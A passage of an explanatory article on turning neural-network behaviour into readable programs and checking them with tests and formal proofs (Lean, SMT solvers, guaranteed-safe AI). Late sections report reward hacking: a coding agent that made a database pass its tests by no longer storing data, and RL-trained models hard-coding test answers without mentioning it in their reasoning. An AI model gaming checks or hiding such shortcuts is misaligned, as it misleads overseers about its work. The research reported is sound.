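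The search also makes it harder to interpret the finding that larger models are easier to fit. Hayes and colleagues suggest that this is because each head in a larger model has a narrower job. But TinyLlama has almost five times as many heads as GPT-2, so the search has more programs to choose from, which would raise TinyLlama's best scores anyway. When each head has to use its own program, GPT-2 scores higher than TinyLlama. The appendix also describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate and GPT-2's matches as more confident, which seems inconsistent with average scores of 79% for Llama-3B and 69% for GPT-2.

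### Running the model with programs inside

A program can have a high overlap with a head's attention and still miss what matters for the model's output, since the output could depend on a small part of that attention. Hayes and colleagues therefore used causal replacement, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap.

One measure of the damage was perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16% on the kind of stories used to write the programs. Replacing 5% of TinyLlama's heads with a simple positional pattern raised it by more than 1,000%.

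The models also answered multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. Hayes and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy until they had replaced 30–40% of the heads. But each score comes from only 200 questions, so a drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

The control experiment replaced heads with randomly chosen programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that looks at the first token. The table shows accuracy with a quarter of the heads replaced this way.

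| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-2 small | TinyLlama | Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 26.8% | 28.7% | 27.7% |
| PIQA | 50% | 56.3% | 48.0% | 48.3% |
| SciQ | 25% | 38.5% | 25.5% | 32.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 31.0% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| Social IQA | 33% | 37.0% | 36.2% | 36.8% |
| COPA | 50% | 52.7% | 55.3% | 52.3% |

When given the wrong programs as a control, TinyLlama and Llama-3B did little better than guessing on most of the benchmarks, so the choice of program clearly matters. The categories were not cleanly separated, so some of the "wrong" programs may have resembled the right ones. This probably made the control less harmful, which strengthens the result.

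But a wrong program can do more harm than no program, because it feeds the model information from the wrong places. Deleting the head would be a tougher comparison. Hayes and colleagues cite earlier findings that many heads can be removed. Replacing such a head shows only that the program is harmless, not that it does what the head did.

GPT-2 has many heads that attend mainly to the first token, and removing them may do little harm. The first position receives no information from later ones, so a head that always attends to it gets no information about the rest of the text. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of their high-scoring programs are simple. They also suggest that replacing a few heads sometimes improved accuracy for the same reason that removing unnecessary heads can improve it.

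The main result may depend heavily on such heads, since the quarter of heads replaced first had the highest overlap. Across all heads, higher overlap was associated with a smaller rise in perplexity (a rank correlation above 0.9 in every model). This may be because the programs fit high-overlap heads better, or because the heads that are easiest to predict also matter least.

### When the network has another route

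Deleting a head can also be harmless because another part of the network does the same job. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) found a clear case of this in a modified model the size of GPT-2 small. The model had to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double, in 1,280 prompts. Somani wrote programs for the attention patterns of two heads that seemed to be involved.

| Version of the model | Correct |
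|---|---|
| Both heads deleted | 1,256 |
| Programs in place of both heads | 1,257 |
| Programs in place, with their own weights adjusted | 1,280 |
| The adjusted version with both program heads deleted | 1,256 |

The first row shows that the programs fixed only one more prompt than deleting the heads would have, though they look about 98% successful if you read only the second row.

Somani first tried to remove the remaining errors by retraining the whole model around the programs. The model eventually answered all 1,280 prompts correctly, but deleting the programs then changed none of its answers. The original network already had another route that could answer 1,256 of the prompts without either head, and the retraining had extended it to the other 24. Somani therefore froze every other weight and adjusted only those that determine what the two program heads read and write. The model then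 answered 24 more prompts correctly with the programs than without them. When Somani isolated the path through one of the program heads, deleting that head reduced the number of correct answers to 640, the number expected from guessing.

The result applies to a model that Somani altered to contain the programs. Somani explicitly does not claim that the original heads worked the same way.

### Where a head looks and what it passes on

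Even a program that perfectly predicts a head's attention covers only half of what the head does. Suppose two heads both attend to the previous token, but one passes on which word it is and the other passes on whether it is an adjective. The same program fits both heads, and both would keep working in the replacement test because the network still supplies the values.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to cover both halves in GPT-2 small. They split each head's output into features (recurring patterns of numbers) and looked for rules that predict when a feature is active. One of their illustrations is a rule that promotes "English" when a Canadian city appears earlier in the text and the current word is "speaks".

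Some rules have exceptions that are hard to find by reading examples. One feature becomes active at the end of web addresses, when "://" comes before "com". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature. Friedman and colleagues tested first-layer features of this kind by adding up to four copies of a distracting token to the text, and the features grew weaker with each copy. They also found features that depend on how often a word has appeared.

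About 100 simple rules per feature described most features well, though they worked less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all. Even so, 100 rules is a lot to read for one feature of one head, and a head's output seems to need a much longer description than its attention pattern.

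### Rewriting a layer in English

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, attempted a similar replacement with explanations in prose. Working at the research group EleutherAI, they chose the feed-forward part of the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They first trained a wider substitute for it with 32,768 units, of which only 32 are active at a time. Then they proceeded as follows:

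1. A language model looked at texts in which a unit was active and wrote a one-sentence explanation of the unit.
2. Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, read the explanation and a new text, and rated from 0 to 10 how active the unit should be.
3. Software rescaled the ratings and put them into Pythia in place of the units' real activity.

With every unit replaced, Pythia predicted text about as badly as if the layer had output only zeros. It was roughly as good as a version trained on 10–15% of the data. The wider substitute caused part of this loss, since Pythia was only as good as a version trained on 25% of the data even when the substitute's units kept their real activity.

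Paulo and Belrose blame explanations that are too vague about when a unit is inactive. Llama correctly identified inactive units about 80% of the time, which would leave more than 6,000 units wrongly switched on. Even 99% accuracy would leave over 300 wrongly switched on, compared with 32 that should be active. Rescaling removed many of the false activations but also switched off units that should have been active.

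A Python function needs no second model to judge borderline cases, and it returns zero wherever its conditions aren't met. It also takes much less compute to run. Testing the English explanations on 10,000 texts required about 327 million predictions from Llama.

However, the two experiments differ in which part of the model they describe, as well as in their use of code. Many attention patterns depend on position, which is easier to express in Python than the meanings that feed-forward units often respond to. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes a compromise, a structured language with separate elements for exact tokens, forms of a word, categories of meaning and context. It makes descriptions more consistent, but a person or model still has to judge which words belong to a category.

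### Rules and equations for other parts

Feed-forward units are easier to describe when a model works with explicit rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 25 million weights that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They fitted a small decision tree to each unit. A typical rule checks for an empty square followed along a diagonal by an opponent's piece and then the player's own, a pattern that makes the empty square a legal move.

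In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 units with an *R*² above 0.7. When Singh and colleagues replaced units like these with their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they deleted the units or fixed them at their average activity, accuracy fell sharply. Together, these results are stronger evidence than replacement alone, because they show that the units matter and that the trees can replace them.

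The trees, however, receive the true position of every piece, while the network has to compute it from the list of moves. The rules therefore explain how the network gets from a board to a legal move, but not how it reconstructs the board.

In 2026, researchers also replaced the numbers that a network uses to represent its input. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, used an equation instead of a program:

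*E* = *W*(Σ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*.

For the sentence "cats chase dogs", each *f* is a list of numbers for a word, and each *r* is a list for its role, such as subject or object. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. "Dogs chase cats" contains the same words but gets a different result because "cats" and "dogs" have swapped roles. *W* and *b* convert the sum into the network's format.

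McCoy and colleagues replaced networks' internal representations with ones computed from this equation, and the networks behaved much the same. They tested small networks and seven language models, including GPT-OSS-20B, which they studied on arithmetic, logic, code and language. They could edit the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. People can read the equation's structure but not the learned lists of numbers in it, and the rest of the network still has to turn the representation into an answer.

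Coding agents can also help investigate components, although their explanations may be in prose rather than code. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had agents explain 163 components of 84 small transformers built from known RASP programs. For each component, the agent observed its activity, proposed what it does, and tested the proposal by writing code that changed the component.

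The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right role from five options for 79% of the components. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. The agents did worse at describing exactly what a component does, and no model averaged above 0.59 out of 1. Most of the stronger models' first guesses fitted their observations, and the failures tended to come later, from incomplete tests or code that didn't run. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded.

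## Checking the program with tests, exhaustive search and proof

Readers can run a program, compare it with a model, or prove something about it, whereas they can only decide whether to believe a written explanation. The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it establishes if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Run the program twice on the same inputs | It works on those inputs, and its outputs repeat |
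| Compare it with the model on fresh random inputs | The two probably differ on no more than a certain share of such inputs |
| Search for inputs on which the two differ | They agree wherever the searcher thought to look |
| Try every possible input | They agree everywhere |
| Prove a stated property of the program | The property holds for every input, even if there are infinitely many |

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but it covers only the property that somebody stated, and usually only the program, not the model.

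### Running, comparing and searching

Running a program twice on the same input can reveal inconsistent answers as well as crashes. If the shop's returns function looked up today's date instead of receiving a number of days, its answer could change from one week to the next, and nobody could reproduce an old decision.

A comparison with the model gives a number. Suppose the program and the model differ on a share *p* of all inputs. The chance that *n* independent random inputs reveal no mismatch is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

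*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* matches and no mismatches, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that the true mismatch rate is at most about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. A hundred matches give a limit of about 3%, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million matches.

For the 49,189 matching game states in Breakout, the formula gives about 6 in 100,000. But successive states aren't independent, because the ball barely moves from one to the next. If the states came from 100 games, it would be safer to treat each game as one trial. The matches would then show only that at most about 3% of games contain a mismatch.

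Random inputs are also a slow way to find a small difference. Suppose the shop's model accepts an unopened parcel on day 30 and the program refuses it, but they agree on all other days. If the day for each test parcel is picked at random from a year, there is about a 76% chance that 100 parcels will all miss day 30. An analyst who suspects the cutoff can find the mismatch immediately by testing days 29, 30 and 31.

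A search that finds nothing gives no such percentage, because the searcher chose the inputs. Clark Barrett, a computer scientist at Stanford, said in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that testing and scanning tools find many problems, but their users never know whether another remains.

Trying every input, where possible, removes that doubt. The returns function takes a number of days and two yes/no facts, so ten years of days make about 14,600 combinations, and a computer can run them all in well under a second. But the shop's language model takes emails as input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ strings of 50 words, so nobody can compare the model with the program on all of them.

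### Carrying a proof over to the model

Suppose somebody proves that the program *f* never breaks a certain rule about its outputs. Wherever the model *M* gives the same output, it obeys the rule too. The model can break the rule only where the two differ, so if they differ on a share *e* of inputs,

Pr[*M* breaks the rule] ≤ Pr[*M*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] = *e*.

The house-buying program recovered from Gemini, for example, can never recommend a house that costs 150,000 or more. It matched Gemini on 87 of 100 houses, so Gemini may have recommended such a house in up to 13 cases. Because 100 houses is a small sample, the upper limit on how often Gemini would do this across similar houses in general is higher, at about 20% with 95% confidence.

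A low limit on overall disagreement can still allow the model to fail for everyone in a small group. If 3% of the shop's customers threaten a bad review, a surrogate can agree with the model 97% of the time even if the model breaks the rule for every one of those customers.

An analyst who can query the model could instead check the rule directly on the model's answers. On the same inputs, this gives a limit at least as low on how often the model breaks the rule, because every violation is a mismatch with the program, but a mismatch need not break the rule. The advantage of using the program is that the analyst can measure its agreement with the model once and use that rate for every rule later proved about the program.

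If the shop replaces the model with the program, the proof applies to every decision, so *e* no longer matters.

Software engineers have the same difficulty with their own systems. Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, points out that many verification tools check a model of a system instead of the system itself. An engineer can prove that a design keeps records consistent across several computers, and then make a mistake when writing the code. Crichton prefers languages that let people prove things directly about the code that will run.

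### Proving a property of a ten-line program

Suppose an agent writes this version of the shop's function for Christmas:

```python
def accept_return(days, opened, faulty, christmas):
    if christmas:
        limit = 60
    else:
        limit = 30
    if days > limit:
        return False
    if faulty:
        return True
    return not opened
```

The shop can check the specification's rule "Accept every faulty item" with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, software that determines whether any values can make a set of logical and arithmetic conditions true. Barrett helped create one such solver, cvc5, which Amazon's systems call billions of times a day.

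The solver doesn't try parcels one by one. It looks for a single parcel that breaks the rule, meaning one that is faulty and that the program refuses. The program refuses a parcel either because it is late or because it is on time, not faulty and opened. With *L* for the limit, ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the solver has to satisfy

faulty ∧ [(days > *L*) ∨ (days ≤ *L* ∧ ¬faulty ∧ opened)].

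The part after ∨ is impossible, since a parcel can't be both faulty and not faulty. The part before it is possible, because *L* is 30 outside the Christmas period and the solver can find, for example, a faulty parcel returned after 31 days. The agent has put the deadline check before the exception for faulty items.

If the agent moves the two lines about faulty items above the deadline, the program refuses only parcels that aren't faulty. The condition becomes

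faulty ∧ ¬faulty ∧ [(days > *L*) ∨ (days ≤ *L* ∧ opened)].

No values can satisfy this, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves that the program accepts every faulty item, whatever the number of days.

A failed proof is useful too, because it often helps locate a bug. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude to apply formal verification tools to the company's software for building agents. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a few prompts produced 16 proposed changes to the code, though the work didn't prove all of the software correct.

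Solvers work well on programs like this one, but not always on complicated ones. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, describes how easy it is to write something that keeps a solver running for hours with no sign of whether it will finish.

### Lean and the compression library

In Lean, somebody writes the proof and the computer only checks it. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the same file can contain a program, a theorem about the program and the proof. Its creator, Leo de Moura, explained to Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that people need to trust only the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks each proof, no matter who wrote the proof or whether anybody understands it.

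Proving a program correct used to be laborious. Langley cites seL4, a verified operating system kernel written in C, whose team spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program. Language models have made it easier because they can write proofs, and Lean rejects the invalid ones.

The best-documented example is lean-zip, a compression library by Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers. De Moura describes the method in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026):

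1. Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean.
2. The new version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude stated important properties as theorems and proved them.
4. Claude began writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the first.

The main theorem covers every file *d* smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level *l*:

decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*.

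The proof shows that compressing and then decompressing a file returns exactly the same file, up to a size limit. The limit comes only from how Claude built the proof, and slides by Lean (2026) show a later version in which the user sets it. The project took about 660 sessions with Claude Code over two months, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026).

Step 4 works because a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. It also makes regeneration much safer, because Lean can recheck a theorem after every change. Lorica reports that agents repeatedly optimised lean-zip in this way. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, while a version written in Rust took 5.77 seconds. However, lean-zip used more memory, and some other libraries were still faster.

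A program can be proved correct without being readable. *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes agents that wrote 1,053 lines of assembly, the low-level language closest to a processor's own instructions, to play the counting game FizzBuzz as fast as possible. Few people could follow the code, but a single Lean theorem covers every byte it prints on up to 64 threads. Readers can rely on the theorem to know what the program prints, but it doesn't explain how the program works.

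### What lay outside the proofs

Gopinathan also looked for bugs in lean-zip and reported the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code had been verified, and told Claude to attack it. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it fail. After about 19 hours and 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code.

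It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes could crash the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. When a program requested an enormous amount of memory, the size calculation overflowed and the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes. The theorems hold only if the runtime works, so proving them could not have exposed this bug.

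The kernel can have bugs as well. On 28 July 2026, the release notes of Lean (2026) announced a fix for one that let a malicious program get a proof of a false statement accepted. The independent checker nanoda didn't have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which made Lean display a tiny bogus proof of the theorem as checked. Hardly anyone would run into such bugs by accident, but an agent rewarded for passing the check might look for them, so it makes sense to use several checkers.

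A more ordinary risk is that the theorem is not the one people think it is. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for any whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and any *n* of at least 3. In Lean these numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

OpenAI published 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, but for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees only that the code passes could easily assume so. Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the theorem that classifies finite simple groups, and the Lean statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

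According to Xena, the existence of the Lean proof is the best evidence that this statement is right. A mistake in the definitions would presumably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable. Such evidence is much weaker for programs, because people who describe what a program should do are likely to leave something out, and it is easier to prove that a program meets a specification with fewer requirements.

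### Checking an agent's reasoning

Researchers have also tried to check an agent's reasoning for a conclusion, instead of a program that makes decisions. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* for agents that answer questions about software. The agent explains its answer in prose, and a language model turns the explanation into facts and rules in Datalog, a logic programming language. Software then determines what follows from them.

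One example is a program that sets *d* to 2 and passes *d* to an output function that should receive only zeros. The facts are that *d* isn't zero and that the output function receives *d*. The software applies the rule that the program is unsafe if any nonzero variable reaches the output function, so it classifies the program as unsafe.

A full check requires two things:

- the agent's claims follow from what the code really does;
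- the desired conclusion follows from the agent's claims.

Sistla and colleagues checked only the second. Their method validated the agent's reasoning on 13 of 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before setting it. When agents judged whether two pieces of code were equivalent, the method caught 6 of their 8 wrong judgements.

However, if the agent misread the example and claimed that *d* was zero, its argument would still be logical and pass the check. Agents make this kind of mistake. Sistla and colleagues asked Gemini models about a loop that reads a character from a text before checking whether the position is within the text. In several runs the models answered that the loop was safe, although it fails if it starts beyond the end of the text.

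Murphy, Babikian and Chechik (2026), in *Abductive Vibe Coding*, assume that the agent has no reliable knowledge. The agent has to build a tree of claims, with "this program does what the user asked" at the top, and break each claim into smaller ones until someone can check them directly. A solver checks whether each claim follows from those below it, and other tools check what they can about the code. The user gets the remaining claims as a checklist, and if all of them are true, the program is adequate.

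One example program flags bank accounts for possible money laundering. It adds points for risk factors, such as 6 for transactions with high-risk countries and 3 for an account less than 90 days old, then sends the account for review at 4 points and flags it at 8. Software can prove that a higher score never leads to a milder decision, but no one can prove that 6, 3 and 8 are sensible numbers, so that claim is listed as unproven.

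The example also shows why a person has to read the list carefully. The user asked for a whole-number score, but the agent's formal version of the request allows any real number, and the program rounds the score to two decimal places. This would pass an automated check, because the program satisfies the formal version. The user also asked for explanations that don't speculate, but one of the program's seven fixed messages says that documented factors "may explain some observed activity", which is arguably speculation.

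Murphy and colleagues include both questions in the checklist, so an attentive user should notice the problems. They haven't yet tested whether users do.

VeriCoT, a method from 2025, checks written reasoning about everyday subjects by translating each step of a chain of thought into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether the step follows from earlier steps and explicitly listed premises, including common-sense ones. A language model does the translation and supplies many of the premises, so a step could pass the check even if its translation or premises are wrong.

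In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) proposes applying such checks before an agent acts. The agent's plan becomes a set of logical rules, and the agent may carry out the plan only after a solver proves that it satisfies the safety rules. For example, a safety rule could forbid sending customer data outside the company. The solver can check whether the plan includes this step without considering the agent's reasons for it.

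Some reasons can't be expressed in formal logic. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (baby steps, 2026) proposes that agents save these reasons together with the inputs they relied on. Software can then check that the inputs are still accurate and make the agent reconsider if they change. Better agents can later review the reasons, which software can't check.

All of these methods can establish that an argument holds together. None of them shows that the model reached its conclusion through that argument.

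### Proved code as a route to safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a much more ambitious case for proof in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They expect AI systems to become more capable than people, at which point testing will no longer be enough, because a system might behave well in every test and badly afterwards. A proof would still hold, because even a superintelligent system cannot do what is mathematically impossible.

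One proposal would use neural networks to discover how to do things. Other AI tools would then extract the learned knowledge and algorithms from the networks and rewrite them as ordinary code. An AI would prove that the code meets a specification, and a simple checker would confirm the proof before anyone ran the code. People would not have to trust the AI that found the proof, because checking a proof doesn't require the enormous intelligence that finding it may take.

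Tegmark, Omohundro, Joar Skalse and others developed the idea further in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

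The guarantee can be a probability, for example that the chance of a certain kind of harm is below some limit.

So far, researchers have extracted complete programs only from small networks. This is less of an objection than it may seem, because a coding agent could write a replacement program from scratch instead of extracting one from the network.

People also used to object that proofs took too much work. Projects such as lean-zip have weakened that objection considerably, at least for tasks that people can describe precisely. De Moura acknowledges that compression is such a task, and that it is simpler than a database or a distributed system.

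The remaining objection, and the most serious, is that nobody knows how to write the specification for the tasks that matter most. "Never recommend homeopathy" is fairly easy to state, but "never harm the patient" would need a definition of harm and a mathematical description of the human body that predicts the effect of each treatment. If that description is wrong, even a program with a flawless proof can recommend a fatal treatment.

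Supporters can reply that narrow guarantees are still worth having, and that AI systems can help people write specifications and find gaps in them. Both points are reasonable, but narrow guarantees don't add up to a proof that an AI system is safe. De Moura also asks who decides what counts as correct for something like a voting system or a medical device. Writing the specification down lets people see that choice and argue about it.

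### Specifications with something missing

Even a simple specification can lack the most important requirement. Lorica (2026) reports in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described a coding agent that made a small database about six times faster. The database passed all its tests, but it had stopped storing data. The agent had noticed that the test values followed a pattern, so its new code calculated each value when a test read it.

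Stoica and colleagues distinguish two gaps that allowed this. A requirement gap occurs when the written requirements omit something people want. Here, nobody had written that the database must store whatever its users supply. A model gap occurs when the tests assume conditions that don't hold in real use. The tests used predictable values, while real users store names, photographs and passwords that no formula can reconstruct.

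De Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed", unlike a set of tests. This is true only of the properties stated in the specification. If the specification requires that reading a key returns the last value stored under it, for every possible value, the agent's trick fails. If it omits that requirement, a proof of everything else would still succeed, just as the tests did.

The same gap exists in theorems that sound complete. A function that accepts every parcel satisfies "Accept every faulty item". A compression library that returned every file unchanged would satisfy lean-zip's main theorem, which doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller. The gap does no harm in lean-zip, because people also measure how well it compresses.

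The danger grows when an agent is trying to make the program faster, because it has a reason to drop whatever slows it down. Suppose the database's owners add the rule about reading and writing, and the agent proves that the program follows it. If the specification doesn't mention power cuts, the agent could keep all the data in memory and never save it to disk. The database would be faster and the proof would still be valid, but a power cut would erase all of the data.

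## How a program that runs can still mislead

A program can run without errors and match a model's outputs, yet still mislead readers about how the model reached a decision. Prose explanations have most of the same faults, but people can expose many of them in a program by running it on new inputs, replacing one of its parts, or renaming its variables.

### Several programs fit the same behaviour

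In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described what he called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. As *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts, two statisticians can fit equally accurate models to the same data and draw different conclusions about what produced it. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the set of equally good models as every model *f* for which, in symbols,

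*L*(*f*) ≤ (1 + ε) *L*\*,

where *L* is the error, *L*\* is the lowest error found and ε is a small tolerance. If the best model is wrong 10% of the time and ε is 0.05, the set includes every model that is wrong up to 10.5% of the time.

The same thing happens with programs. Both of these check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10:

```python
def by_sorting(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers) == [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10]

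def by_counting(numbers):
    return len(set(numbers)) == 10   # no number appears twice
```

If every number is between 1 and 10, the two programs always agree, because ten different numbers in that range must include all of them. The numbers 1 to 9 and 11, for example, would tell the programs apart, because only `by_counting` accepts them. But if the model can only receive numbers from 1 to 10, no query can distinguish the two programs.

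Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used this task to study networks whose outputs don't reveal their method. They wrote six RASP programs, four that sort and two that count, and made 100 transformers from each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. To find out whether two networks, A and B, use the same method, they compared the networks' internal activity:

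1. Make a variant of A by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour.
2. Record the activity of A, B and the variant on the same inputs.
3. Check whether A is at least as similar to its variant as to B.
4. Do the same with A and B swapped, and repeat the whole procedure *n* times.

If A and B use the same method, A should resemble its variant more than B only about half the time. If they use different methods, it should nearly always do so. With *s* for the number of times that a network was closer to its own variant, the score is

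1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

Each round makes two comparisons, so a network that is closer to its variant half the time has *s* = *n* and a score of 1. If it is always closer, *s* = 2*n* and the score is 0. The average score was 0.01 between sorting and counting networks and 0.43 within the sorting group.

The method also works on some language models. Given the start of a sentence, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families do this in different ways. The scores fit those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them.

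A high score shows that two networks share a method, but it doesn't identify the method unless somebody already knows how one of them works. Looking inside the networks may not identify it either. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit in a network can match several algorithms, and one algorithm can match several circuits.

Even proof that two programs behave identically does not show that they work the same way inside. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), researchers trained several policies to imitate the same expert and verified that they behaved identically, although they differed internally. Combinations of these policies could do better than single ones when conditions changed, which suggests that the internal differences matter under new conditions.

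A surrogate program is one of several that could represent the same model. For example, the puzzle mistakes had a median of two matching programs, and some attention heads were best matched by programs written for other heads. Decision programs don't have this problem because they don't stand for another model.

### The program stores answers

A program can also give the right answers because they are written into it. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) showed that training can easily produce such programs. They used reinforcement learning to train small Gemma models to repair faulty programs. Each prompt included some tests, and the reward depended only on passing those tests.

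The models soon passed almost all of the visible tests, but only about 32% of the hidden tests for the same tasks. More and more of their programs were lookup tables that listed the visible inputs with their answers.

In one task, the program had to determine whether a small pattern appears in a larger grid. The prompt included eight tests and told the model not to hard-code them. After standard training, the model did so anyway, in roughly this way:

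```python
def contains_pattern(puzzle):
    answers = {test_1: "Yes", test_2: "No", test_3: "Yes"}   # and five more
    return answers.get(puzzle)
```

The model's written reasoning didn't mention the lookup table it went on to write. It repeatedly listed special cases such as empty input, then proposed sliding the pattern across the grid, which would have been a real solution. After standard training, the models' reasoning almost never showed that they were going to write a lookup table.

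Jia and colleagues made the reasoning more informative by changing how training adjusts the weights. In the most reliable version, only the written reasoning contributes directly to the adjustment. Models trained this way still wrote lookup tables, but usually included them in their reasoning first.

Here the program was a better explanation than the prose, because anyone could see the table in the code or run the program on a ninth grid and find that it had no answer.

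Hidden tests work less well if the writer may have seen the answers elsewhere. *ALIAS* (2026) tested language models on writing specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how systems behave. Claude Opus 4.8 got 30.1% of its attempts right with the original task descriptions. When the researchers changed the names in the descriptions, the figure fell to 19.7% with random names and 20.0% with meaningful ones. Since meaningful names did little better than random ones, the model had probably been recalling published specifications. But the grading depended on names, so the drop may overstate how much of the logic the model had recalled.

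A program that mixes a rule with stored answers is harder to detect, because the rule may handle most hidden tests. One sign is that the program gets longer as the agent receives more examples, because its table of stored answers grows. A correct rule should stay about the same length even if the number of examples doubles.

A lookup table is sometimes the right surrogate. A model that names the capital of each country has presumably memorised them, and no short rule would produce the same answers. In that case, a program with a clever rule would be misleading.

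### Names and comments that don't match the code

Names and comments usually have no effect on what a program computes, so a program can work perfectly with false ones. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, describes a classic experiment by Soloway and Ehrlich, in which programmers had to fill in a missing comparison sign. In simplified form, one version was:

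```
max = 1000000
for number in numbers:
    if number ? max:
        max = number
```

The program starts from a very large value, which makes sense only if the missing sign is < and the program finds the smallest number. But its name suggests that it finds the largest, so a reader who trusts the name will choose the wrong sign.

Variable names can mislead even when nobody intends it. Avidan and Feitelson showed programmers six functions from real software libraries, either with the original variable names or with the names replaced by *a*, *b*, *c* and so on. For three of the functions, the original names didn't make people significantly faster. Several people misunderstood a function, and all of these mistakes happened with the original names.

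But removing all the names would be a bad remedy. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) describes an experiment in which professional developers found defects faster when names were words than when they were letters or abbreviations. Experienced developers prefer to rely on names rather than comments, according to a study cited in *How Developers Choose Names* (2021), so a wrong name may do more harm than a wrong comment.

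Misleading names in code can also fool language models. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, had models choose which of two descriptions matched a piece of code. GPT-4o-mini was right 99.0% of the time with both the original names and placeholders such as `var0`. When the names came from the program that the other description matched, its accuracy fell to 76.1%. GPT-3.5's fell from 92.8% to 52.4%, barely better than guessing.

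These are old models, but some newer ones are also affected. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replaced the names in short programs with common but unrelated ones and asked models to predict the output. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to about 76%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only to 98.4%. Both models ran on their default settings, so the gap may partly reflect how much each one reasoned before answering.

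The effect of false comments varies about as much from model to model. In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) added comments that contradicted the code and again asked models for the output.

| Model | Accuracy without false comments | Relative change with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | −0.5% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% | −13.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6% | −27.6% |
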